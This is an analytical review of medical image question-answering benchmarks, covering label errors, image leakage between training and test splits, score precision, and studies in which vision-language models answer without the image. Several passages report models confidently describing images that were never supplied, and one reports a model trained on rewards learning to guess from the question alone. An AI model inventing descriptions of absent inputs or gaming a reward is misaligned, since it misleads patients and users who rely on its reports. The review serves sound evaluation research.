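The basic difficulty is that radiology reports are incomplete. A radiologist who doesn't mention a fracture has probably not seen one, but may not have looked for one. RadVisDial, an older dataset, used reports to answer questions about 13 possible abnormalities and allowed four answers: "yes", "no", "maybe" and "not in report". If a dataset allows only "yes" and "no", its makers have to decide how to answer when the report doesn't mention the abnormality.

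Programs also misread reports. The labels in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, came from a program that searched the radiology reports. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a Google team had a language model reread the reports for its test images, and radiologists reviewed the 1,378 labels on which the two disagreed. The original label was right in 19% of these cases and the language model's in 66%. This implies more than a thousand wrong original labels, although the error rate across all labels was much lower.

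Newer language models do better at writing questions from reports. In *3D-RAD* (Gai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote questions from chest CT reports. Before any filtering, people compared 600 of the questions with the reports and found that 547 (91%) agreed. This check would not catch questions that match the report but can't be answered from the scan.

### The same images in training and test

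Lau and colleagues made the VQA-RAD test split by drawing 300 original questions at random and adding 151 rewordings of them. The remaining questions became the training split. Each image has several questions, so the two splits share images. The Google team found 202 of the 203 test images in the training split.

Suppose a training question asks where the pneumothorax is in an X-ray, and the answer is "right lung". A test question then asks whether the same X-ray shows a pneumothorax. A model that has memorised the X-ray can answer "yes" without being able to recognise a pneumothorax in a new patient. The usual check of removing the image would not expose this. The model's score would still fall sharply, because it needs the image to recall what it learned about that patient.

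The problem may be worse in some studies. The Google paper gives the size of the training split as 1,797 questions, while *Structure Causal Models and LLMs Integration in Medical Visual Question Answering* gives 3,064. The larger number is all 3,515 questions minus the 451 test questions, so it must include all 1,267 template versions. Some of these are presumably versions of test questions, with the same image and answer.

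The Google team made a new split of the 2,248 original and freely reworded questions, with training, validation and test sets of roughly equal size and no image in more than one set. Each set has about the same proportion of closed-ended questions for the head, chest and abdomen, and a similar mix of the 11 question types. The new test set has around 750 questions, which makes scores more precise but leaves far fewer examples for training on VQA-RAD.

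It is hard to say how much the leak inflated earlier scores. Measuring that would require training and testing the same model on both splits, and the Google team deliberately didn't train its model, Med-Gemini, on VQA-RAD. The leak helps only models trained on VQA-RAD, so their scores are the most in doubt.

Only some VQA-RAD studies use a clean split. Kang and colleagues use one that contains only yes/no questions, with 392 in the test set. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* still used the 451 official test questions in 2026, and *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) used only the closed-ended ones. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) used a set of 600 questions about 270 images. The VQA-RAD scores from these four studies aren't comparable because they are based on different sets of questions.

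Images also leak from one dataset to another. VQA-RAD and VQA-Med 2019 both draw on MedPix, and *Separating Capability from Confidence* removed four VQA-Med test images that also appear in VQA-RAD. The Google team dropped 128 VQA-Med questions from its training data for the same reason. *MultiViewDx* (2024) flags its PMC-VQA scores because the model had trained on material from the same archive of papers. MedPix and PubMed Central are also public, so a large VLM may have trained on a test image along with a caption that gives the diagnosis.

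### Questions that experts could not answer

When a radiologist marked Med-Gemini's answers on the new VQA-RAD test, the team left out 44 questions, at least 6% of the test, because the images did not contain enough information to answer them. One possible cause is that the volunteers who wrote the questions also had the images' captions, which the researchers had supplied to help them get the answers right.

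PathVQA seems to have more serious problems. *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (He, 2020), a follow-up by the dataset's lead author, warns that training on noisy or wrong examples produces models that work poorly on new images, and describes a method for detecting and ignoring bad examples.

Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PathOPEN*, had five pathologists rate a sample of PathVQA, which includes diagrams and photographs of organs as well as microscope images of stained tissue. They first kept only images in which a program found more than ten cell nuclei, as a rough test for stained tissue, and 1,241 of the 4,998 images passed. They then dropped open-ended items with fewer than five words in the question or the answer. This removed 86% of the remaining open-ended items and left 612.

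Raters could mark an item as impossible to evaluate if they couldn't understand the question or the image, or if the image didn't support a judgement. They did so in about 17% of ratings of open-ended items and for 17 of 50 yes/no questions. For PathOPEN, the dataset Naeem and colleagues were introducing, the figures were about 1% and zero.

These results come from the makers of a competing dataset, and only one pathologist rated each item. The share of PathVQA yes/no questions rated impossible to evaluate was 70 percentage points higher for one pathologist than for another, though they rated different questions. The 34% figure for yes/no questions is therefore very uncertain. The open-ended result is more reliable, with over 600 ratings, but the filter had already removed most of PathVQA's open-ended questions, so the rate for the full dataset could be quite different.

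Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, pooled questions from five pathology benchmarks, including PathVQA and parts of OmniMedVQA and MedXpertQA. They removed questions that several language models could answer without the image, and two pathologists reviewed the remaining 6,356. The pathologists discarded 126 as too vague, 130 because the image contained revealing text, and 15 because the image and question didn't match. Another 2,125, by far the largest group, were near-duplicates that followed the same template, so a model that had learned one such template would get credit for it many times.

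Reference answers can also be right but hard to match. One VQA-RAD question asks "what abnormality is seen?", and the reference answer is "blind-ending loop of bowel arising from the cecum". That describes how an appendix looks, so the answer "inflamed appendix" might well be right even though it shares no words with the reference. Lau and colleagues marked answers by hand to allow for this. They accepted both "right lung" and "right upper lobe" as answers to "where is the lesion?", but gave "right lung" only half a point when the question asked which lobe.

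### How precise is a score on 451 questions?

Even with perfect questions, a small test gives an imprecise score, because another sample of questions would have produced a somewhat different one. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 70% on the 451 questions of the official VQA-RAD test, this is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 451} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. The same calculation for other tests gives:

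| Test | Questions | Margin for a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, pathology part | 90 | ±9.5 points |
| VQA-RAD, official | 451 | ±4.2 |
| VQA-Med 2019 | 500 | ±4.0 |
| SLAKE, English | 1,061 | ±2.8 |
| PathVQA | 6,719 | ±1.1 |

(The figure of 90 questions is an inference from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report, nearly all of which are multiples of one ninetieth.)

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but 151 of VQA-RAD's 451 test questions are rewordings of others in the test. If a model always got a question and its rewording both right or both wrong, the test would be only as informative as one with about 270 independent questions, and the margin would grow to ±5.5 points. SLAKE's true margin is also larger than the table suggests, because its 1,061 English test questions are about just 96 images, and a model that misreads one scan may get several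 questions wrong.

Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose that, of the 451 questions, model A alone gets 52 right, model B alone gets 38 right, and both have the same result on the other 361. Model A leads by 14 questions, or 3.1 points. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{52+38}/451$, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1 to about 7 points, and a three-point gap on VQA-RAD could easily be due to chance.

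### Current scores

The table below gives accuracy on closed-ended questions. Med-Gemini-2D is the version of Med-Gemini for flat images, and Gemini Ultra is a general-purpose Google model of the same period. Fleming, MedMO and LoFi are medical models that Kang and colleagues compared; LoFi is their own.

| Model | VQA-RAD (new split) | SLAKE (official English split) | PathVQA (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
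| Gemini Ultra (2024) | 64.9 | 70.4 | 62.8 |
| Med-Gemini-2D (2024) | 69.7 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| MedMO (2026) | – | 83.0 | – |
| Fleming (2025) | – | 86.9 | – |
| LoFi (2026) | – | 88.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | – | – | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2026) | – | – | 77.5 |

(A language model judged the SLAKE answers of the 2025 and 2026 models, while the 2024 scores required an exact match.)

Med-Gemini-2D beat Gemini Ultra by 14 points on SLAKE and 21 on PathVQA, both of which were in its training data, but by only 5 on VQA-RAD, which was not. Part of its advantage on the first two may come from having learned the typical wording of the questions and the most common answers in those datasets. Its medical training also helped with new material, as it led by 78.1% to 62.4% on the chest X-rays in VQA-RAD.

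PathVQA shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are much newer and more capable than Med-Gemini-2D, yet they score 6 to 12 points lower on PathVQA's yes/no questions, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same questions. Med-Gemini-2D was trained on PathVQA's own questions, and this apparently helped it more than two years of general progress helped the newer models. That is a reason to doubt that a high PathVQA score shows skill in pathology.

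Models score lower over all questions than on closed-ended ones alone. On SLAKE, Kang and colleagues report 84.9% for LoFi, 81.6% for MedMO and 80.0% for Fleming. LoFi leads MedMO by about three points on a test of 96 images. *MedEyes* (2025) reports 70.7% on VQA-RAD, 79.1% on SLAKE and 64.8% on PathVQA for its medical model.

On the pathology questions in MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.9%, while several open medical models scored no better than the 21% expected from guessing. On a pathology part of OmniMedVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.8%, the much smaller pathology model PathGen-LLaVA scored 68.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 61.2%. The two tests therefore rank models quite differently. Zhang and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered many of the questions correctly without the image.

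## Do high medical scores depend on the medical image?

Other models besides Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 also answer medical questions without the image. A team at Microsoft Research released stress tests of medical benchmarks in September 2025 and published them in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The tests mostly use quizzes from two journals. Questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) show a picture, sometimes with only the text "What is the diagnosis?", and offer five options. Questions from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, include a written patient case.

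### Taking the image away

The Microsoft team first ran each model on 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions, with and without the images. It also hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that people could not answer without the image.

| Model | JAMA, image | JAMA, no image | NEJM, image | NEJM, no image | 175 questions, image | 175 questions, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
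| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

(Accuracy in percent. All the models are OpenAI's except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is Google's.)

GPT-5's score fell by 13 points on the NEJM questions and by fewer than four on the JAMA questions when the images were removed. Its JAMA score without images was higher than its NEJM score with them. Its 86.6% on JAMA is therefore a poor measure of how well it interprets medical images.

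On the 175 hand-picked questions, four of the five models scored 34% to 38% without the pictures, compared with 20% for random guessing. With five options per question, a model would score about 37.7% if it knew the answers to 22% of the questions and guessed the rest. Adding the pictures still raised GPT-5's score by almost 29 percentage points.

The team also had three board-certified clinicians rate several benchmarks on ten scales, including the number of reasoning steps and whether a person could answer from the text alone. They rated the NEJM questions as demanding in both reasoning and image reading, and the JAMA questions as demanding in reasoning but mostly solvable from the text. They judged that VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA depend on the image but need little reasoning. They rated OmniMedVQA low on both reasoning and image reading, and GPT-5 scored highest on that benchmark (87.4%).

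Higher scores on question benchmarks also didn't carry over to report writing. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question benchmarks in the study, but GPT-4o's chest X-ray reports matched the radiologists' slightly better on every measure the team used.

### Why GPT-4o scored 3.4%

Without the images, GPT-4o got six of the 175 questions right, while random guessing would get about 35. It mostly declined to answer, and the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. On a question about dermatomyositis, a skin and muscle disease, it wrote that it could not view the image and asked for a description. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose the right disease.

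Refusing to answer without the image is arguably the better behaviour here, because nobody can diagnose a rash from the words "What is the diagnosis?" If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a reply that it is missing would prompt the patient to send it again, while a confident diagnosis would hide the failure. GPT-4o also seems to have refused selectively. On the JAMA questions, where the written case often contains enough information to answer, it scored 68.9% without the images, only a point lower than with them.

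However, the instructions required the models to choose one of the options. A blank answer on a multiple-choice test gets no credit, so a model trained to do well on tests has reason to guess. The results therefore show how models behave under exam instructions, and some that guessed might behave differently with a patient.

The team's robustness score, an average over five tests, handles refusal inconsistently. On the 175 questions, models lose points for accuracy above chance without the image, so GPT-4o gets full marks and GPT-5 gets 0.78. On the full NEJM and JAMA sets, models lose points for any drop in accuracy when the image is removed, so GPT-5 gets 0.93 and GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell further, gets 0.88. The second deduction is hard to justify because it penalizes models for needing the image, which the benchmark is supposed to require.

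### Changing the options

If GPT-5 could not see the rash, something else pointed to dermatomyositis. The Microsoft team looked for it by changing the options on the 175 questions while keeping the right answer among them. This is what happened to GPT-5:

| Options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| Shuffled | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| One distractor replaced by "Unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 |
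| One distractor replaced by another disease | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| Two replaced | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| Three replaced | 24.3 | 86.3 |
| All four replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Without the image, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by ten questions out of 175 and did not change o4-mini's, so the position of the right answer explains little. Replacing the distractors had a much larger effect, and GPT-5 scored exactly at chance when all four were replaced.

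A clue in the wording of the question would still have been there after the options changed, so the clue must have been in the original set of options. The right disease might stand out among them, for example because it is the one that makes a good photograph. Alternatively, because the NEJM quizzes are public, a model that saw a question in training might recognise its five options and recall which was right. New distractors would weaken both effects, so the test can't tell them apart.

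The rise from 66% to 91% in the right-hand column is harder to interpret. The team takes it as a sign that the image has more influence once the textual shortcuts weaken. A simpler explanation is that the new distractors were easier to rule out from the image. NEJM's editors presumably choose distractors that look like the correct disease, and the "plausible alternatives" picked for an experiment may not look as similar.

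The "Unknown" option let the models decline to answer without breaking the instructions, but they seldom chose it. Without the image, three of the four guessing models scored higher when "Unknown" replaced a disease, as expected if they ruled it out and guessed among the remaining four options. In one worked example, about a brain malformation, GPT-4o was the only model to choose "Unknown".

### Swapping the image

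Removing the image creates an unnatural situation, and a model may guess when it has no image yet use the image when it has one. Replacing the image with a different one avoids this problem. For a set of NEJM questions, the Microsoft team kept the question and options but swapped in an image of a disease that had been a distractor. The team found the new images with Google Image Search, matched them to the originals by image type and body part, and checked each by hand. The former distractor is now the right answer, so a model that ignores the image and repeats the old answer gets the question wrong.

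| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 |

The team takes GPT-5's 32-point drop as evidence that it relies on learned associations instead of interpreting the image. But GPT-5 also used the image a good deal, since a model working from text alone could hardly reach 51.7% when the text still points to the old answer. Its real ability to recognise these diseases is probably closer to 52% than to 83%. The difference between the two scores probably comes from the original answer options, memory of the original pictures, or the new pictures being less typical of their diseases.

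The errors also vary in kind. When the team put a picture of porphyria in the dermatomyositis question, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis. When it put a picture of a cerebral aneurysm in the brain-malformation question, all five chose Paget disease, which looks like an ordinary misreading because it was neither the old answer nor the new one.

A model's explanation is not enough to determine whether it used the image. The team checked some explanations by hand and found correct answers whose explanations described features that were not in the image. Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini.

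### Were the models out of date?

The study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in September 2025 but not when it appeared in a journal in June 2026. The size of the effect may be different in today's models, which may read images better or decline to answer more often. The models' age matters less for judging the benchmarks. If GPT-5 could get 83% of the JAMA questions right from the text alone, the text of those questions contains enough information to answer them, whichever model is used.

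A test of a later model supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly answered 79 of 100 VQA-RAD questions correctly with the images and 69 without them. The Microsoft team did not use VQA-RAD in its image-removal tests, so this is not a direct repetition. The sample is also small, and many VQA-RAD questions are yes/no, which makes guessing easier. But the model kept about seven-eighths of its score without the images, so that score does not mainly reflect reading scans.

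### Four smaller models and five kinds of missing image

Researchers disagree about how to remove an image, and the choice affects the result. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, using 100 questions each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. They gave the models the real image, the real image cut into small squares and shuffled, blurred or damaged versions of it, a similar image from another question, a uniform grey image, or no image.

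All four models have 7 billion parameters and start from Qwen2.5-VL. Two had extra training by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on PMC-VQA questions with images. Zafar and colleagues built the fourth, CORAL.

| Model | Real image | Grey | Shuffled | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| + rewards on text questions | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
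| + rewards on image questions | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL scored nine points higher with a grey rectangle in place of the image than with no image at all, so studies that remove the image in different ways could report quite different accuracies for the same model.

The most striking result is in the third row, where the model trained on questions with images scored almost as well without the image (54.8%) as with it (58.8%). A model rewarded for right answers can improve by guessing better, without using the image, if the question narrows the options enough. The training questions came from PMC-VQA, which also supplied a quarter of the test, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that dataset.

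CORAL's training tries to fix this by changing the reward. For each training question a program finds a very similar image with a different reference answer, and the model answers the question for both images. Its reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^*] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}(v, q) \neq \hat{a}(v^-, q)]$$

where $a^*$ is the right answer, $v$ the real image and $v^-$ the similar one. The first part is 1 for a correct answer. The second adds half a point if the answer changes when the image does, so a model that guesses from the question alone can never earn it.

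This design has a gap because the reference answer attached to the similar image belongs to a different question. If the first question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the second is "Which organ is this?", the answers "yes" and "lung" differ, but the heart may be enlarged in both X-rays. The model would then earn the extra half point for changing an answer that should have stayed the same.

The evidence that CORAL relies on the image is mixed. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL, the model it came from, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 12.5. The share of questions answered wrongly with the real image but correctly with the shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. But CORAL gave the same answer for the real and the shuffled image 70% of the time, against 52% for Qwen2.5-VL, a result that Zafar and colleagues call unfavourable. Its accuracy without any image rose by 16 points,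 more than its accuracy with the image, so by this test it depends on the image less than Qwen2.5-VL does. CORAL's training images also came from three of the four benchmarks it was tested on.

In a second experiment, Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with its nearest neighbour on ten benchmarks, with 500 questions each, and kept the old reference answers. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on the general ones. This suggests that the models' answers to medical questions depend little on which patient's scan they are given. Part of the difference probably arises because the models scored lower on the medical questions to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall, and because two similar chest X-rays often share the right answer to a yes/no question, while two similar charts seldom share a number.

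### Questions that contain their answers

A simpler reason some medical questions need no image is that a model can answer them from general knowledge or by guessing a common label. *RadImageNet-VQA* tested several VLMs without images, both on its own CT and MRI questions and on older datasets. On two of the older ones, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the models still answered between 11.5% and 33% of the questions correctly. One question asks where the left renal vein connects to. It connects to the inferior vena cava in nearly everybody, so the answer is in any anatomy book. Another asks which organ in the picture is part of the urinary system. A third asks what disease is visible in the right lung, and MedGemma answered "pneumonia" with and without the scan, since that is the most common label for lungs.

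On the new dataset, accuracy without images was 2% to 10% on open-ended questions and about 25%, the level of chance, on multiple-choice questions. The dataset's makers attribute these low scores to how they wrote the questions. They phrased each template in several ways, and for questions about disease they chose wrong options that affect the same part of the body as the right answer.

If the question is "What pathology is shown in this scan of the knee?" and the options are a torn meniscus, a gallstone, a brain infarct and a lung nodule, the word "knee" is enough to find the answer. Even without that word, a model could recognise a knee in the scan and pick the only knee disease on the list without noticing the tear. If the other options are a patella problem, a muscle strain and a ligament injury, neither shortcut works, and the model has to tell one knee problem from another. The makers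 did not run the same questions with distractors from other regions, so their results can't show how much of the improvement is due to this rule. But the fall in GPT-5's score when the Microsoft team replaced the distractors does show that the choice of options can matter a great deal.

Models could still guess some answers without the image. The language model in the medical VLM Lingshu got 9.4% of the open-ended questions right without images, often by naming a common disease for the region in the question, such as osteoarthritis for a knee. Without an image, MedGemma chose "no pathology seen" almost every time it was offered, so it was right about nearly all the healthy scans and wrong about nearly all the others. About 28% of the benchmark's images are healthy, so always giving that answer scores close to chance.

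Models can fail to use the image even when a dataset requires it. With the scans, the best model named the disease in 30.6% of the open-ended questions, and most stayed below 20%. Asked whether a scan showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 was right 27.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%, while always answering "no" would have scored about 28%. The dataset's makers suspect that safety training makes these models reluctant to report an abnormality. GPT-5's accuracy also varied widely with the wording. When the right answer was "no", it scored 73.7% on "Are there signs of..." and 8.4% on "Is there evidence of... in this image?", though the two phrasings came with different scans.

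### What the options and the picture give away

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, including the NEJM and JAMA quizzes and MedXpertQA. They gave 13 versions of open models four different sets of inputs:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6 |
| Question and options | 54.0 |
| Image and options | 43.8 |
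| Options only | 29.7 |

Adding the image to the text raised scores by less than nine points on average. The models did worse with the image and options than with the question and options, which fits the pattern in the JAMA results. Much of the information in these datasets is in the text.

Wang and colleagues trained a program to guess the answer from the options, without the question or image. It used features such as the length of the options and the name of the source dataset. It got 51.7% of the JAMA questions right, where chance is 25%, and 57.8% on a dataset called MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%.

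To test whether such clues affect models, they rewrote only the answer options. For example, if the right answer was the longest and most specific, GPT-5.4 proposed an equally specific distractor. Seventeen model versions then answered the old and new forms 20 times each.

| Clue removed | Question pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer longer than the rest | 306 | −6.6 points |
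| Only the right answer mentions a place or direction | 101 | −4.8 |
| Distractors with words like "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 |

A rewritten distractor might lower accuracy simply by being more plausible, even in a model that had never used the clue. Wang and colleagues found that after the length repairs, models chose the rewritten distractor 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, so the rewriting drew answers towards the changed option instead of making the whole question harder. They acknowledge that more plausible wording could contribute to this shift. Medical reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs valid.

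A medical image can also give away the answer through text printed on it, such as the name of the disease or another label. As with scene-text questions, removing the image would not expose this shortcut, because the text disappears with it.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for printed text that overlapped with the options, then check which cases revealed or strongly narrowed the answer. They found 65 serious cases, under 1% of the questions. Only 15 could be repaired directly, and 14 of those passed a further check by models. The pathologists who reviewed questions for Zhang and colleagues rejected about 2% because text gave away the answer, so the problem is probably small in most benchmarks and can't explain why scores are high overall.

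Arrows, circles and boxes are more common. Wang and colleagues erased such marks from 200 images and had models answer again. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.6 points and one version of Qwen3.5 lost 3.8. Some other models often mentioned the marks but lost little without them, so mentioning a clue is poor evidence that a model depends on it. Medical devices such as tubes, coils and surgical screws can reveal that a patient has already been treated, but the audit confirmed only nine problem cases out of 1,347 candidates.

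Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 questions, repairing some of them, for a subset called MedQA-MM. Without images, models get 5.2% of these right, far below random guessing. The score is this low because the selection favoured questions that depend on the image, and so probably discarded many that models could guess. Given the full input, models score only 26.6%, and slightly more, 28.5%, without the question text.

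Part of the subset's difficulty seems to come from bad questions. Of 70 sampled errors, 29 came from faults in the question or its data, the largest group, while 21 were failures of reasoning and 15 were failures to read the image. So although the subset makes guessing from text much harder, a low score on it is weak evidence that a model can't interpret medical images.

### A patient's history is evidence too

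A doctor can legitimately diagnose a JAMA case before opening the image, because the patient's age, symptoms and history make some diseases much more likely than others. A radiologist who knows that a patient has had a fever and a cough for a week will interpret a faint shadow on the lung differently. A high score without the image is therefore not a fault in itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a patient's history can affect a diagnosis. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a certain history have pneumonia, and that an X-ray gives the right result for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it. Before the X-ray, the odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1. A positive X-ray multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 36 to 1, or a 97% probability. A negative X-ray divides them by 9, giving 4 to 9, or 31%.

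A doctor who uses both sources will diagnose pneumonia when the X-ray is positive and not when it is negative, and will be correct for 90 of the 100 patients. A model that ignores the X-ray and always answers "pneumonia" will be correct for 80. The gap is only ten percentage points, although the doctor depends on the X-ray for every patient. Among the 20 patients without pneumonia, the doctor is correct for 18 and the model for none.

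If a model's score drops only slightly when the image is removed, the model may be ignoring the image, or the text and the image may usually point to the same answer. Swapping the images gives better evidence than removing them because it creates cases where the image contradicts what the text suggests, which can distinguish the two explanations. The JAMA scores are compatible with good clinical reasoning, but they can't show whether a model reads the images.

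Wang and colleagues define a shortcut by what each question is meant to test. A chest tube may be the subject of one question but give away the diagnosis in another. An arrow may be needed to show which spot the question is about, and age and sex are often medically necessary. The researchers removed personal or social details, such as occupation, travel, housing or ethnicity, from 302 questions where this did not change the medical content, then compared models' answers before and after. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma often mentioned these details but seldom went from right to wrong without them. GPT-5.4 and the smallest Qwen3.5 model went from right to wrong more often. Such a change is a fairer sign of a shortcut than the presence of the detail, because the question could still be answered as intended.

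Models can also rely too heavily on misleading text. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) had two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, explain their answers to VQA-RAD questions. A language model then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as "left" to "right", and the VLM received the altered version as evidence along with the question. Both models followed the altered text more often when a grey rectangle replaced the scan.

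## Do recent general-purpose models still answer without the image?

By 2024, researchers knew that VLMs could answer many questions in general-purpose benchmarks from the text alone. MMMU, a set of about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, had become a standard test for new models. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that text-only models could answer some of its questions, either because the picture was irrelevant or because the options gave the answer away. The revised benchmark, also called MMMU-Pro, leaves out questions that text-only models could solve. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions taken from six older benchmarks and checked by hand to make sure each question needs the picture. The best of 16 models scored under 60% on it. A text-only model could solve over half of ScienceQA, one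 of those older benchmarks, as *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) notes. Filters like these remove questions that the text-only models of the time could answer, but later models know more and may have trained on the published questions.

### Describing images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models behave when the image is missing. The paper defines a mirage as an answer that describes an image nobody supplied, without any sign of doubt. It distinguishes this from a hallucination, which it defines as a false detail added to a real input.

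In one test, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 received 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without any images. All of them described non-existent images in over 60% of cases on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with microscopic details that fit its answer.

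The rate depended on the prompt, and rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when a common evaluation instruction told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than their APIs until the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1".

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers overall named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompts falsely stated that there was one attachment, which gave the model some basis for answering as if there were an image. The same thing could happen in practice if an upload fails after the software has told the model about it.

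The 60% figure may be somewhat too high because of how Asadi and colleagues counted mirages. GPT-5 judged each response from its text and counted it as a mirage unless the response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar judge, the smaller GPT-4o mini, against 420 responses labelled by people. The judge caught 96% of the mirages people had identified, but only 48% of the responses it flagged were among them. Some of this disagreement doesn't apply to the original study, because Ahmed and colleagues often gave the model a wrong image, and a judge that reads only the text will flag a response that accurately describes that image.

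### How much accuracy survives

A mirage can still contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without the visual input. Three were medical (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA's image questions and MicroVQA, which is about microscopy), one was MMMU-Pro, and two were about videos. For each model and benchmark they calculated

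$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

The models' scores averaged 70% to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

The ratio does not correct for chance. The VQA-RAD part consists of 430 yes/no questions, for which chance is 50%. If a model scored 75% with the scans and guessed at random without them, its mirage score would be 67%. Applying the correction for guessing from the section on marking to both accuracies before dividing them gives a fairer ratio. Asadi and colleagues published the number of questions each model answered correctly without images for three benchmarks, two of which have five options per question:

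| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 25% |
| **MedXpertQA, image questions** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |

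(The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.)

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep more than half of their apparent knowledge without the images, which is a lot for benchmarks about microscopy and clinical pictures. Gemini 3 Pro keeps between a quarter and a third.

Gemini 3 Pro's results also conflict with a central claim of the study, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 points without the images and gained 37 with them. On MedXpertQA, it scored 38 and gained 40. Its mirage score on MMMU-Pro was 55%, so it would need to average about 90% on the other three benchmarks to reach the reported range of 70% to 80%. The counts may come from a separate run.

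On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark filtered to be hard for text-only models, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them. Asadi and colleagues describe its questions as having four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

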